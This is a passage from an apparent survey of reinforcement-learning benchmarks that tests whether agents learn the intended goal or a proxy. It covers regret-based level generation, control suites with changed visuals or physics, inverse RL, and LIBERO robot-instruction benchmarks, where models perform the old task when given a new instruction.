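Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return on each level. The researchers computed it with a shortest-path algorithm, and in Keys and Chests they also had to compare 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests. This is infeasible in most environments, so their practical alternative uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved on each level instead.

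In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomization. Suppose the mouse could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one because it keeps gathering keys. If it usually opens one, its estimated regret is about 0, while its true regret is about 2. The adversary therefore drops the level even though the mouse still has much to learn from it. The estimate favours ordinary levels, which have ten chests, because the mouse is more likely to come across chests there by chance. ACCEL's edits appear to have worsened the results by giving it more ways to follow a biased estimate.

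The same weakness should affect any agent that always pursues its proxy. If a mouse always goes to the corner and never touches the cheese, its highest and current returns on a separating level are both 0, so the estimate is the same as for a level with the cheese walled off. The estimate can work only if the mouse sometimes gets the cheese by accident, which is more likely in a small maze than in a task with several stages.

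In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) studied these methods for other reasons and found related problems with two common regret estimates in a simulated robot navigation task. Neither estimate reliably identified the levels the agent could still learn from, and one rose slightly with the agent's success rate, so training spent much of its time on levels the agent had already mastered. They suggest choosing levels by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and 0 when it never succeeds, so it too would pass over a separating level on which a committed proxy-seeker always fails.

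*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in mazes where a locked door occasionally blocks the way and the agent has to fetch a key. Mazes that require the key are rare among random ones, much like separating levels. PLR did extremely badly with the older regret estimates and much better with a new one, which uses the agent's own predictions of future reward to judge what it has missed. The p(1 − p) rule also did poorly. But to avoid impossible mazes, the new estimate gives a score of 0 to any level the agent has never solved, so the difficulty with proxies remains. *TRACED* (2025) adds a correction for errors in predicting how the environment will change, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still describes misestimated regret as a fundamental challenge for the field.

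An experiment with small language models gives an idea of how many accidental successes training may need. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, used text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest but occasionally only a hammer works, so the model should switch tools after the key has failed a couple of times. Their training method compares several attempts at the same puzzle, and a group of attempts can teach the switch only if at least one of them switches and wins. Before training, the researchers calculated how many such groups to expect. When they expected about 10, one run in ten learned to switch. Half the runs learned it at about 35, and nine in ten at about 80.

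In these puzzles, more training largely made up for the rarity of examples. No run learned to switch when only 1 in 232 relevant decisions in the pre-training data showed it, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times as much training. That is more encouraging than the result in Cheese on a Dish, but the two problems are different. The language model rarely tried the right action, whereas the mouse rarely met a level where the right action mattered, and on all the others it was rewarded for going to the dish.

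The outcomes were also close to all or nothing. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine rules, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some but not all. Runs with identical settings could end at opposite extremes. If agents in mazes behave similarly, an average return of 0.5 over several training runs might mean that half the runs learned the true goal and half the proxy. A benchmark should therefore report the result of each run.

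### A few levels are enough for a test, if it scores them separately

If 1% of a benchmark's test levels are separating, pursuing the proxy lowers an agent's average score by at most 0.01. If the test has 1,000 levels and an agent succeeds on 90% of them, the choice of levels alone gives a standard error of about 0.0095, and differences between training runs add to it. The average therefore can't reliably distinguish an agent that pursues the cheese from one that pursues the corner.

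The same test contains ten separating levels. If these were scored separately, one agent might succeed on nine and the other on none, which would be enough to tell them apart. Ten would be too few in CoinRun, where an agent that ignores the coin still hits it more than half the time, because a difference between six and nine successes could easily be luck. With a hundred such levels, a difference between 60 and 90 would be convincing. A hundred levels are easy to generate, and a designer can make a test set entirely out of them. Training is harder because the agent also learns from all the ordinary levels, which can outweigh the separating ones.

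This assumes that the designer has guessed the proxy. Rutherford and colleagues propose a test that could help when nobody has. They run the agent on 10,000 random solvable levels, rerun it on the small percentage where it did worst, and report the new success rate. The second run corrects for levels selected through bad luck. If 1% of the levels are separating and the agent fails on all of them, they should make up most of its worst 1%, and its success rate there will be close to 0 even if its overall average is excellent. Someone still has to look at where the agent went, since the worst levels may just be difficult. The test also can't reveal the proxy if the generator never produces a separating level, as in the original CoinRun.

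Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer a more informative way to present results when the suspected proxy is a place. They made 122 versions of one maze, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed but putting the cheese in a different square each time. They coloured each square by the agent's average return when the cheese was there. Under weak training, agents do well for few cheese positions. With a larger share of separating levels or a better training method, they succeed over a larger area, although some agents still fail at isolated positions for no obvious reason.

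Suppose one agent always gets the cheese in the half of the maze nearest the corner and never elsewhere, while another gets it half the time everywhere. Their average scores are the same, but only the first agent's map suggests that position still influences the goal. The published maps each show one maze and one of eight training runs, so they are illustrations more than measurements. Averaging over many mazes would be easy in a grid this small. The equivalent for CoinRun would be a plot of success against the coin's distance from the right-hand end, with a second line for the invisible coin.

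## Control tasks with changed appearance or changed physics

Moving a coin or a piece of cheese is a good test of an agent's goal because the reward comes from reaching an object. In many other benchmarks, the reward depends on how a machine moves, such as whether a simulated robot walks or a cart keeps a pole balanced. To test generalization, designers change either what the agent sees or how its body responds, and they usually keep the reward rule fixed. Changing the appearance rarely makes two goals conflict, but changing the physics can, provided the agent still acts competently.

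### New colours, backgrounds and camera angles

The two main appearance benchmarks build on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks, each with a maximum return of 1,000. The original suite keeps the camera, lighting and background constant. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Distracting Control Suite* that every change in the image is therefore relevant to the task, so an agent never has to learn what to ignore.

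Their benchmark adds three distractions to six of the tasks. It shifts the colours of all bodies, puts video clips in the background and moves the camera, but leaves the physics unchanged. The distractions appear in both training and testing. At the easy level, each colour channel shifts by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the backgrounds come from four videos. The medium level doubles both numbers. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) still uses the easy level, with four videos for training and four different ones for testing.

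One of the best methods in 2021, which learned from randomly cropped images, averaged 820 without distractions. With distractions that stayed fixed within each episode, it averaged 317 at the easy level and 165 at the medium level. Combining distractions lowered its score more than their separate effects would suggest. At the easy level, it kept 88% of its score when only the camera changed, 92% when only the colours changed and 60% when only the background changed. Multiplying these gives about 48%, but it kept 39% when all three changed. When medium distractions changed from frame to frame, the methods scored barely higher than a baseline whose camera faced away from the scene.

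*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which uses a stricter split. The agent trains in one fixed environment and is then tested on four sets. Two recolour the background, the floor and the robot, one mildly and one strongly. The third replaces the sky with a video, and the fourth replaces the entire background. On a task where a cart has to swing up a pole, an agent trained with random cropping scored 763, 590, 373 and 110 on the four sets. Hansen and Wang's method scored 859, 805, 758 and 429.

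Later methods have closed much of the gap. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare ten of them in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*. The table compares the scores of an older method, DrQ, and their own, T2RD, on the harder colour and video sets.

| Task | DrQ, new colours | T2RD, new colours | DrQ, new background | T2RD, new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
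| Walker, walk | 520 | 849 | 121 | 444 |
| Walker, stand | 770 | 964 | 252 | 895 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 365 | 965 | 100 | 616 |
| Finger, spin | 776 | 984 | 38 | 833 |
| Cart-pole, swing up | 586 | 857 | 136 | 725 |

No method scores best on every task. On the harder video set, *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) reports scores of 845 for the cart-pole and 971 for standing, but only 490 for spinning, where an older method reached 910. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) trained agents on clean images and tested them with seven kinds of distraction. Their method averaged 778 on six control tasks, compared with 599 for the system they built it on. *From Observations to Events* (2026) uses a successor to Hansen and Wang's benchmark, and this successor also has test sets that combine new colours with video.

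### Ignoring pixels and choosing between goals

A walking robot's task stays the same when the background changes from a plain sky to a street scene. The new background tests whether the agent ignores irrelevant pixels, but it normally doesn't give the agent another goal to pursue. If the score falls, the most likely explanation is a capability failure in which the agent can no longer tell what its body is doing.

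A high score rules out proxies that depend on the changed pixels. T2RD's score of 964 for standing with new colours is good evidence that the agent doesn't need the robot to be its usual colour. But the score gives no evidence about whether the agent aims to keep its torso upright or its head high, because both aims lead to the same behaviour whatever the background.

Hansen and Wang found a cue that could lead an agent to learn a proxy goal. The methods they compared with their own tended to rely on features such as shadows, which may correlate with reward in training but can be missing in the test. Removing the shadow shows only that the agent needed it. A more informative level would keep the shadow but move the light, so that the shadow no longer matched the robot's posture. Even then, an agent whose goal is to cast a shadow of a certain shape would act like one whose goal is to stand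 upright but which judges its posture by the shadow. The test therefore couldn't distinguish a wrong goal from bad information about posture.

Recolouring a target comes closer to testing which goal an agent has learned. In the Reacher task, an arm has to bring its tip to a target. Suppose the target is always red in training, and an agent learns to go to whatever is red. If a test turns the target blue and leaves nothing else red, the agent has nothing to pursue, and it scores as badly as an agent that has lost control of its arm. To distinguish the two, the test would need a competing object, such as a red ball somewhere else. An agent that moved smoothly to the ball would be competently pursuing red things instead of the target. Stone and colleagues' benchmark includes Reacher and recolours all bodies, which should include the target, but it adds no competing object. At the easy level,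 the colours also shift so little that a red target stays reddish.

Some designers deliberately keep the cue to the goal unchanged. In one of Wang and colleagues' robot tasks, an agent must reach a red target on a table. They test it by changing the colour or texture of the background while keeping what they call "key information". This makes sense for measuring robustness to background changes, but an agent that seeks redness gets the same score as one that seeks the target.

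In Hansen and Wang's own robot task, an arm must push a yellow cube to a red disc, and the return is roughly the number of steps, out of 50, that the cube spends on the disc. Their method's return fell from 21.3 in training to 18.0 with random colours and 13.9 with video backgrounds. A tester could check whether the agent had learned to push cubes or yellow objects by giving it a yellow ball and a blue cube and recording which one it moved. The designer would have to decide beforehand which choice was right, as with the yellow gem and the red line in Langosco and colleagues' maze.

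The training methods that do well on these benchmarks partly settle such questions in advance. *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels* (2020) concluded that data augmentation, which alters the training images, looked promising, and that recent advances in representation learning were not enough. One common augmentation passes each image through a random filter that changes colours and textures but preserves shapes. Wang and colleagues' method requires the agent's internal description of the task to stay the same when the image changes in this way, which builds in the assumption that colour doesn't matter. This should discourage the agent from using colour as a proxy when the goal is a shape, but it could do harm when the goal is the yellow object. Park and colleagues found that several kinds of augmentation worked well with their method, so the choice may have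 little effect on scores on these tests, though it could greatly affect which goal the agent learns.

### New masses, lengths and forces

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) deliberately varies the dynamics "instead of the goal or rewards". It uses four classic control problems and two simulated robots. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, it varies the strength of the push and the pole's length and mass. In MountainCar, where a car climbs a hill, it varies the car's mass and engine force. For the robots, it varies motor power, torso density and joint friction.

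Each task has three versions. The default version keeps the parameters fixed, the random version draws them from a range around the defaults, and the extreme version draws them from just outside that range. Torso density, for instance, is 1,000 by default, 750 to 1,250 in the random version, and either 500 to 750 or 1,250 to 1,500 in the extreme version. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the default version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one.

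None of the agents receives the parameters as input. Two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, train on whatever version of the environment they get. EPOpt concentrates on the tenth of sampled environments with the lowest returns. RL² has a memory and two episodes in each environment, so it can try to infer the physics. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over the six tasks.

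| Method | Default version | Random version, in training and test | Versions unlike those in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| RL² with A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |

The plain algorithms did surprisingly well, and RL² was hard to train. EPOpt improved PPO on average, but with A2C it usually failed to learn even the default version. Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. A2C succeeded in 94% of unfamiliar CartPole episodes, but PPO's success rate on Hopper, a one-legged robot, fell from 86% on the default version to 10% under unfamiliar physics.

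CARL allows more variation, with 145 adjustable features. Kirk and colleagues' survey lists it among the environments whose reward can change, but according to *Contextualize Me*, only 4% of those features affect the reward, while 99% affect the dynamics. In one experiment, an agent that trained on 64 CartPole pole lengths without observing the length finished about 40% fewer episodes than specialists that each trained on one length. Showing agents the parameters helped on some tasks. For a simulated walker in surroundings of varying viscosity, agents that received the viscosity as an input learned faster and failed less often on new values. On a pendulum of varying length, showing the length made no clear difference on average.

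*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) defines nine difficulties of running real systems and implements them on DeepMind Control tasks in the Real-World RL suite. It reports that leading agents failed quickly even under mild disturbances. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) adapted two of the suite's robots to camera input. Actions take effect 3, 6 or 9 steps late and rewards arrive 10, 20 or 40 steps late, but a camera image doesn't show how long these delays are. The settings also include noisy actions and altered bodies. These tests mainly measure control under difficult conditions, although late rewards could plausibly encourage agents to learn proxies for the goal during training, since the robot may be doing something else by the time the reward arrives.

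### How a stronger engine could reveal a goal

Changing the physics can reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal, even when the reward rule stays the same, because two goals that required the same action may now require different ones. *Contextualize Me* gives a minimal example, though it does so to argue that agents need to know the context. In one version of the task, an action leads to a state worth 10. In another, the same action leads to a state worth 1, while the first state is still worth 10. An agent that wants to reach the first state should now choose a different action, but an agent that simply favours the original action will repeat it.

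Packer and colleagues' version of MountainCar probably contains such levels already. The default engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so the car has to roll back up the opposite slope to gather speed. An agent that aims for the hilltop and one that has only learned to roll back first therefore start the same way. The random version includes engines up to five times as strong, which should be able to push a car of default mass straight up. On those levels, an agent that aims for the hilltop should drive forward at once instead of wasting time rolling back.

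The benchmark's score would probably not reveal the difference, because an episode counts as a success if the car reaches the top within 110 steps, and a powerful car should manage that even after an unnecessary detour. The car's path would show the difference, but it could be misread. As in Irpan and Song's case of hidden gravity, the plain agents can't know at the first step that the engine is strong, so one trained only on weak engines may roll back because that is its best guess about how to reach the top. A fair test would show the agent the engine's force, or give it a memory and judge what it does after the first push.

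### Inferring rewards from behaviour in several environments

Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, gives this idea a mathematical basis. Observing an agent in one environment usually isn't enough to identify its reward function, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) asks how much of this ambiguity an experimenter can remove by watching the same agent in several environments.

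They start from a result by Ng and Russell. If R lists the reward for each state, then an observed policy π is optimal exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here P_π and P_a are the matrices of transition probabilities between states under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The condition means that the agent could never gain by taking action a once and then returning to its policy. Each new environment changes P_π and P_a, which adds inequalities that the same R must also satisfy. A reward function that fits the first environment may violate an inequality from the second.

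Some ambiguity always remains, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every state, never changes what the agent should do. A reward of zero everywhere also fits any behaviour. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with complete control over the dynamics can remove the rest of the ambiguity to any desired precision, as long as the agent isn't indifferent between all states. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent, which reveals how much the state is worth. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

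Their small example changes only the walls of a maze. In the first layout, the agent always takes a shortest route to a square x. It would do this if it valued only x, but also if it valued another square, y, a little. The experimenter then moves the walls so that y is 4 steps away and x is 11. If the agent now goes to y, it must place some value on y.

With a discount factor the observation even yields a number. Suppose γ is 0.8, the two routes are separate, and the agent can stay on either square and collect its reward at every step. Going to y is better only if

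0.8⁴ R(y) > 0.8¹¹ R(x),

so y must be worth more than 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of x. If the agent still prefers x when it is 10 steps away, y is worth at most 0.8⁶, or about 26%, of x. The reward rule stayed the same throughout. Amin and Singh treat walls as part of the dynamics because they determine where an action leads, whereas Kirk and colleagues would call this a change of layout, but the inference works the same way under either name.

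In a simulated test, Amin and Singh hid one square worth 10 and five worth 1 in a 10 by 10 grid. Even the best of many attempts to infer the rewards from a single maze misjudged at least one square by more than 5. Choosing a series of mazes to rule out as many reward functions as possible recovered the rewards effectively. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to resolve ambiguity about the reward, specifically to generalize to new tasks. Proxy goals create the same ambiguity, because an observer who has only seen the coin on the right can't tell whether the agent is pursuing the coin or just moving right.

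### Competence under the new physics

Amin and Singh's guarantee assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment. Trained agents often don't, so a low score on the physics suites is weak evidence of a wrong goal. When Hopper succeeds in only 10% of unfamiliar episodes, its failures are probably falls, and a fall is poor evidence of what the robot was trying to do. Some settings also make success impossible for any agent. For example, *CARL* lets the motor torque of a two-legged walker range from 0 to 200, and at 0 no policy can walk.

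More training would restore competence, but it could also spoil the test. If the car in MountainCar practises with strong engines, it loses a point for every step it wastes rolling back, so the training discourages the proxy. Moving a coin largely avoids this problem, because an agent that can already run and jump needs few new skills to reach it. Mazes with visible walls have a similar advantage. A tester could let a robot learn the new physics on a different task, then return it to the original task and see which objective it follows.

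High scores under changed physics are more informative, but they rule out only the proxies that the new physics would defeat. An agent that balances poles of many lengths and masses is not repeating a fixed rhythm of pushes. But in CartPole, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step that the pole stays up, and the episode ends when the pole tilts too far. "Keep the pole upright" and "keep the episode going" therefore require the same behavior for every mass, length and force, so an agent with either goal could score 100% on all three of Packer and colleagues' versions. A test that distinguishes these goals would need a level where the episode continues after the pole has fallen and the agent can choose whether to raise it again.

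Changing the physics can also make the reward rule diverge from what the designer wants. Packer and colleagues' two robots earn reward for progress and lose some for the effort of moving. Moving a heavier torso takes more energy, which changes the reward for the same walk. This is one reason Packer and colleagues measure success by whether the robot covers 20 metres. If the torso were heavy enough, each step could lose more reward than it earned, and the best policy under the reward rule would be to stand still. Their densities probably don't go that far, but in such a level, a robot that walked 20 metres would pass the test while earning less reward than one that stood still and failed.

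## Benchmarks that tell the agent its goal

None of the control benchmarks tests the agent on a new goal. Benchmarks that include new goals usually specify them to the agent, because without a cue even the best agent can only guess, as with the red and blue buttons. They may specify the goal with a sentence, a state to reach, or a sample of states labelled with their rewards.

### Instructions, target states and reward samples

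BabyAI, a family of grid worlds built on MiniGrid, gives the agent its goal as a sentence. A program scatters coloured balls, boxes and keys through some rooms and writes an instruction in a small subset of English, such as "put the blue key next to the green ball". The policy receives the instruction along with its view of the grid, and the reward depends on carrying it out. Because the program assembles sentences from a few parts, a tester can hold out combinations. For example, an agent that has fetched blue boxes and green keys in training might first be told to fetch a green box in the test. XLand's goals combine conditions such as holding one object or being near another, and its designers kept the test games out of training.

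*Meta-World* (2019) provides 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm. It argues that earlier tests of fast learning often varied only something like a robot's running speed, which is too narrow to prepare an agent for an entirely new behaviour. In the multi-task version, a code tells the agent which task it faces. This can't work for a task the agent has never practised, because the agent hasn't learned what the new code means. The hardest version therefore trains the agent on 45 tasks and tests it on the other five, and the agent must work out each task from its rewards. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) found that undocumented changes to the benchmark had made published results hard to compare. It reproduces the old results and gives researchers more control over which tasks go into a set.

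Giving the goal as a target state is more flexible than giving it as a code. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) supplies 85 datasets of recorded behaviour from eight types of environment, covering movement, manipulation and drawing. The agent learns from these recordings without rewards and then has to reach a given state. Any recorded state can serve as a practice goal, so the new part of a test is often the route. For example, if one recording goes from A to B and another from B to C, the agent may have to join them to get from A to C.

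Some recent methods let the tester announce almost any reward rule. The method that Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025) present in *TD-JEPA* learns a list of features φ(s) for each state, and a policy for each task code z, which is a list of weights on those features. To announce a new goal, the tester labels a sample of states with their rewards r(s). Linear regression then finds the code whose weighted sum of features best matches them:

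z = argmin E[(r(s) − φ(s)·z)²].

The agent runs the policy for that code with no further training. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025) improves a related approach that replaces the regression with an average of r(s)B(s) over the sample, where B(s) is a learned summary of the state.

Bagatella's team tested their method on 65 tasks, including some from OGBench, and it matched or beat earlier methods. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, raised scores by an average of 20% by changing the practice goals. Earlier methods drew the task codes for these goals at random, and most random codes reward all achievable behaviours almost equally. Bendib and colleagues instead took their codes from behaviour in the recordings. They point out that test tasks in common benchmarks are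 also plausible movements for the robot, such as jumps and flips. A goal can therefore be new to the agent without being very far from its training data.

These methods can fail in a distinctive way, because an agent with the wrong task code may competently perform the wrong task. Jeen fed noisy observations to one component at a time and found that the agent could misidentify either its own state or the task.

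In Alchemy, the agent dips stones in potions to make them more valuable. Each potion's effects change from episode to episode, and the agent isn't told how, so it has to use up some potions to find out which actions now earn reward.

### An announcement can fit two goals

If an agent fetches different objects from the same room when the text changes, it must be using the text, but it may still misinterpret the words. Suppose every ball in training was red and every box was blue. An agent that takes "ball" to mean "the red thing" will succeed until it meets a level with a blue ball and a red box. The right choice is clearer here than between the yellow gem and the red line, because the instruction says "ball".

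Reward samples can be ambiguous in the same way. In the T-shaped maze, let the first feature be 1 where there is a coin and the second be 1 at the right-hand end. If the coin is on the right throughout the sample, the only feature values are (1, 1), with a reward of 1, and (0, 0), with a reward of 0. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, including (1, 0) for "go to the coin" and (0, 1) for "go right". Choosing the smallest weights, a common way to break the tie, gives (0.5, 0.5), which assigns the same reward to a coin on the left as to an empty right-hand end.

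If the tester adds one more labelled state, an empty right-hand end with a reward of 0, only (1, 0) fits. This takes much less work than retraining an agent on levels that separate the coin from the right-hand end, but it works only if the learned features distinguish the coin from its usual place.

### LIBERO: when the scene gives the task away

Robot manipulation provides the most detailed evidence about announced goals. LIBERO is a popular benchmark in which a simulated arm follows instructions such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket". Researchers use it to test vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Most of these models learn by imitating demonstrations, not from rewards, so the true goal here is the task the instruction describes.

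Leading models score above 90% on LIBERO, but the test is easy to pass by memory. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except for shifts in the objects' positions that are too small to notice. The model often doesn't need the instruction, because the scene alone identifies the task. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) examined the task files of LIBERO's four suites, which have ten tasks each. Every scene in the Object suite has only one task, as do eight of the nine scenes in the Long suite. By contrast, all ten tasks in the Goal suite share one scene.

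Two experiments show how much this matters. *LangForce* (2026) trained a model without instructions, and *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) removed the instructions from models trained with them. With instructions, all the models in the table succeeded on 92% to 99% of episodes in every suite.

| Suite | Does the scene identify the task? | Trained without instructions | OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed | π0.5, instruction removed |
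|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Yes | 99.6% | 98.2% | 56.6% |
| Spatial | Yes, by the arrangement of objects | 90.2% | 83.2% | 68.2% |
| Long | In eight of nine scenes | 86.0% | 85.0% | 71.6% |
| Goal | No | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10.2% |

The Goal suite results are what one would expect from a model that picks one of ten tasks and does it well. In the other suites, a high score is very weak evidence that the model follows instructions.

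*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) explains this with the conditional entropy H(ℓ|v), the uncertainty about the instruction ℓ that remains after seeing the image v. If a scene has ten equally likely tasks, this entropy is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. It falls to 0 when each scene has only one task, and nothing in training then requires the model to use the instruction.

### What LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus changed

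Two teams published harder versions of LIBERO in October 2025. One of them, LIBERO-PRO, changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues ran each task 50 times with three models: OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. Success rates fell from above 90% to as low as 0.0%, mainly when the objects moved or the task changed. With moved objects in the Goal suite, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and π0 scored 0.

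When a string of random letters replaced the instruction, the arm still picked up the bottle of salad dressing and tried to put it in the basket. When the bottle was removed, the arm closed its gripper on the empty spot.

In LIBERO-Plus, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated 10,030 test tasks by varying seven factors. The table gives success rates for two of the ten models they tested.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
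|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Reworded instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Extra or moved objects | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% |

Models have improved since then. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% on the original LIBERO, 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus and 91.2% on LIBERO-Plus's reworded instructions. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus for a model with no extra training for the harder test. LIBERO-PRO remains much harder. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that π0.5 averaged 31.7% with moved objects and 29.6% with changed tasks. The best method it compared required extra training and reached 46.1% and 37.1%.

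None of the seven factors in LIBERO-Plus changes the goal, so its overall score can't reveal a model that ignores the instruction, because rewording doesn't affect such a model. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0% in the Object suite, where the scene is enough to identify the task, and 53.2% in the Goal suite, where the model needs the instruction. Fei and colleagues then trained a version of the model on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, some with reworded instructions. It scored 100.0% in the Object suite and 55.1% in the Goal suite, so even this training didn't teach it to handle new wording when it needed the instruction.

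This may also explain why Zhou and colleagues make the seemingly contradictory claims that models ignored gibberish and that they were very sensitive to slight rewording. Each claim could be true of a different suite.

### Lost skill, or the old task?

Much of the drop in performance on LIBERO-Plus is probably due to capability failure. Moving the camera or changing the arm's starting pose doesn't give the model a competing goal, and in Fei and colleagues' examples the model locates the target inaccurately or plans a poor path to it.

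Changing only the instruction is a better test of the goal, because the scene stays familiar. In a separate experiment, Fei and colleagues kept the scene the same but asked for a different object. Success fell almost to zero. In the cases they examined, the arm usually carried out the original task, such as picking up the alphabet soup when the instruction asked for butter.

Fang and colleagues measured how often this happens. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, gives each model 50 new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes and scores it on both the new task and the one it learned there. The last column below is 100% minus both rates. The true figure is slightly higher if a model sometimes completed both tasks.

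| Model | Completed the new task | Completed the old task | Completed neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% | 21.0% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% | 45.4% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% | 25.9% |

A model that completes the old task can still see, grasp and place objects. Each model therefore pursued the wrong goal competently in at least 45% of episodes. The remaining failures are harder to interpret because some of the new instructions involve objects that were not in the LIBERO training data.

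Fang and colleagues also removed the old target from 15 of the tasks, and average success rose from 20% to 40%. Evidently, the arm had been going to the old object even in some tasks the models could do. The remaining 60% failure rate is a better estimate of how often the models lacked the skill, though in some failed episodes the arm may have gone to where the old target used to be.

The models can follow instructions when nothing else identifies the task. In another test with swapped instructions, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) found that OpenVLA-OFT followed 97% of the instructions where only the instruction identified the task, and none where the layout did. For π0.5, the figures were 97% and 28%.

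### When a name works as an address

An agent can use the instruction without pursuing the object it names. Zhang and colleagues showed this by recording where the gripper first closed. They kept a familiar scene but asked for a different object in it, one that had stood somewhere else when it was the target in training. The gripper could therefore close in three different places: at the location of the scene's old task, where the requested object used to be, or at the object itself.

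| Model | Place of the old task | Requested object's old place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 83.5% | 15% | 0% | 1.5% |
| π0 | 0% | 98.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| π0.5 | 18% | 78.5% | 1% | 2.5% |

An ordinary success rate would make all four models look equally bad, but they fail in different ways. OpenVLA-OFT ignores the new request. π0 responds to it almost every time, but it treats the object's name as a location, much as an agent in the T-shaped maze would if it had learned to read "coin" as "right".

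A tester might object that π0's goal is still the butter and that it is only wrong about where the butter is. Behaviour alone can't settle this, so Zhang and colleagues measured attention inside the models. In π0.5, the parts of the network that process an object's name attended to the object's new position at 6.4 times the average rate for the image. In π0, those parts did not favour the new position. The two models usually made the same mistake, but only π0.5 seemed to have located the object.

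The instruction can affect π0.5's movements by two routes, directly or through the processed camera image. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn while the model tried to pick up objects that had moved. They counted clear reaches for the object, excluding cases where it now stood in another task's usual place. Out of 200 episodes, the model made 29 clear reaches with both routes open, none with the image route blocked and 64 with the direct route blocked. Blocking the direct route also raised the number of completed tasks from 15 to 81. The model could evidently already do many of these tasks, but a learned association between names and places had interfered.

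In the original scenes, the arm reached the right object in 199 of 200 episodes even with the direct route blocked. Both routes led to the same place in these scenes, so success there couldn't show which one controlled the arm.

Strengthening the image route while suppressing the direct one worked even better. With moved objects in the Object suite, π0.5's success rate rose from 16.6% to 40.8% without retraining. For the milk, reaches rose from 0 to 46 out of 50. Results for the barbecue sauce did not improve, and there was little sign in the model's attention that it could pick out the sauce by name. This looks like a genuine capability failure, but the ordinary score would have counted it together with the other failures.

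Strengthening an instruction's influence on a model can backfire. Fang and colleagues developed a method that compares the movements a model produces with and without the instruction, then exaggerates the difference. It raised π0.5's success on LIBERO-CF from 13.2% to 16.8%. But when Zhang and colleagues used it after moving the objects, reaches for the alphabet soup fell from 21 to 5 of 50 attempts. The arm mostly went to the butter, which was now where the soup had been. The method had strengthened the instruction's influence, including its tendency to send the arm to the soup's old location.

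The distance an object moves also matters. When Zhang and colleagues moved targets in the Goal suite and left their old places empty, π0.5 reached all of the targets moved less than 20 cm, 55% of those moved 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of those moved further. A test that moves objects only slightly could miss the problem.

### Why announced goals are still worth testing

Despite these weaknesses, benchmarks that give the agent its goal are the main existing way to test new goals fairly. They satisfy Irpan and Song's rule even though the task changes, so missing information can't explain a failure. A benchmark with a fixed goal could not have revealed that OpenVLA-OFT does the old task when asked to do a new one.

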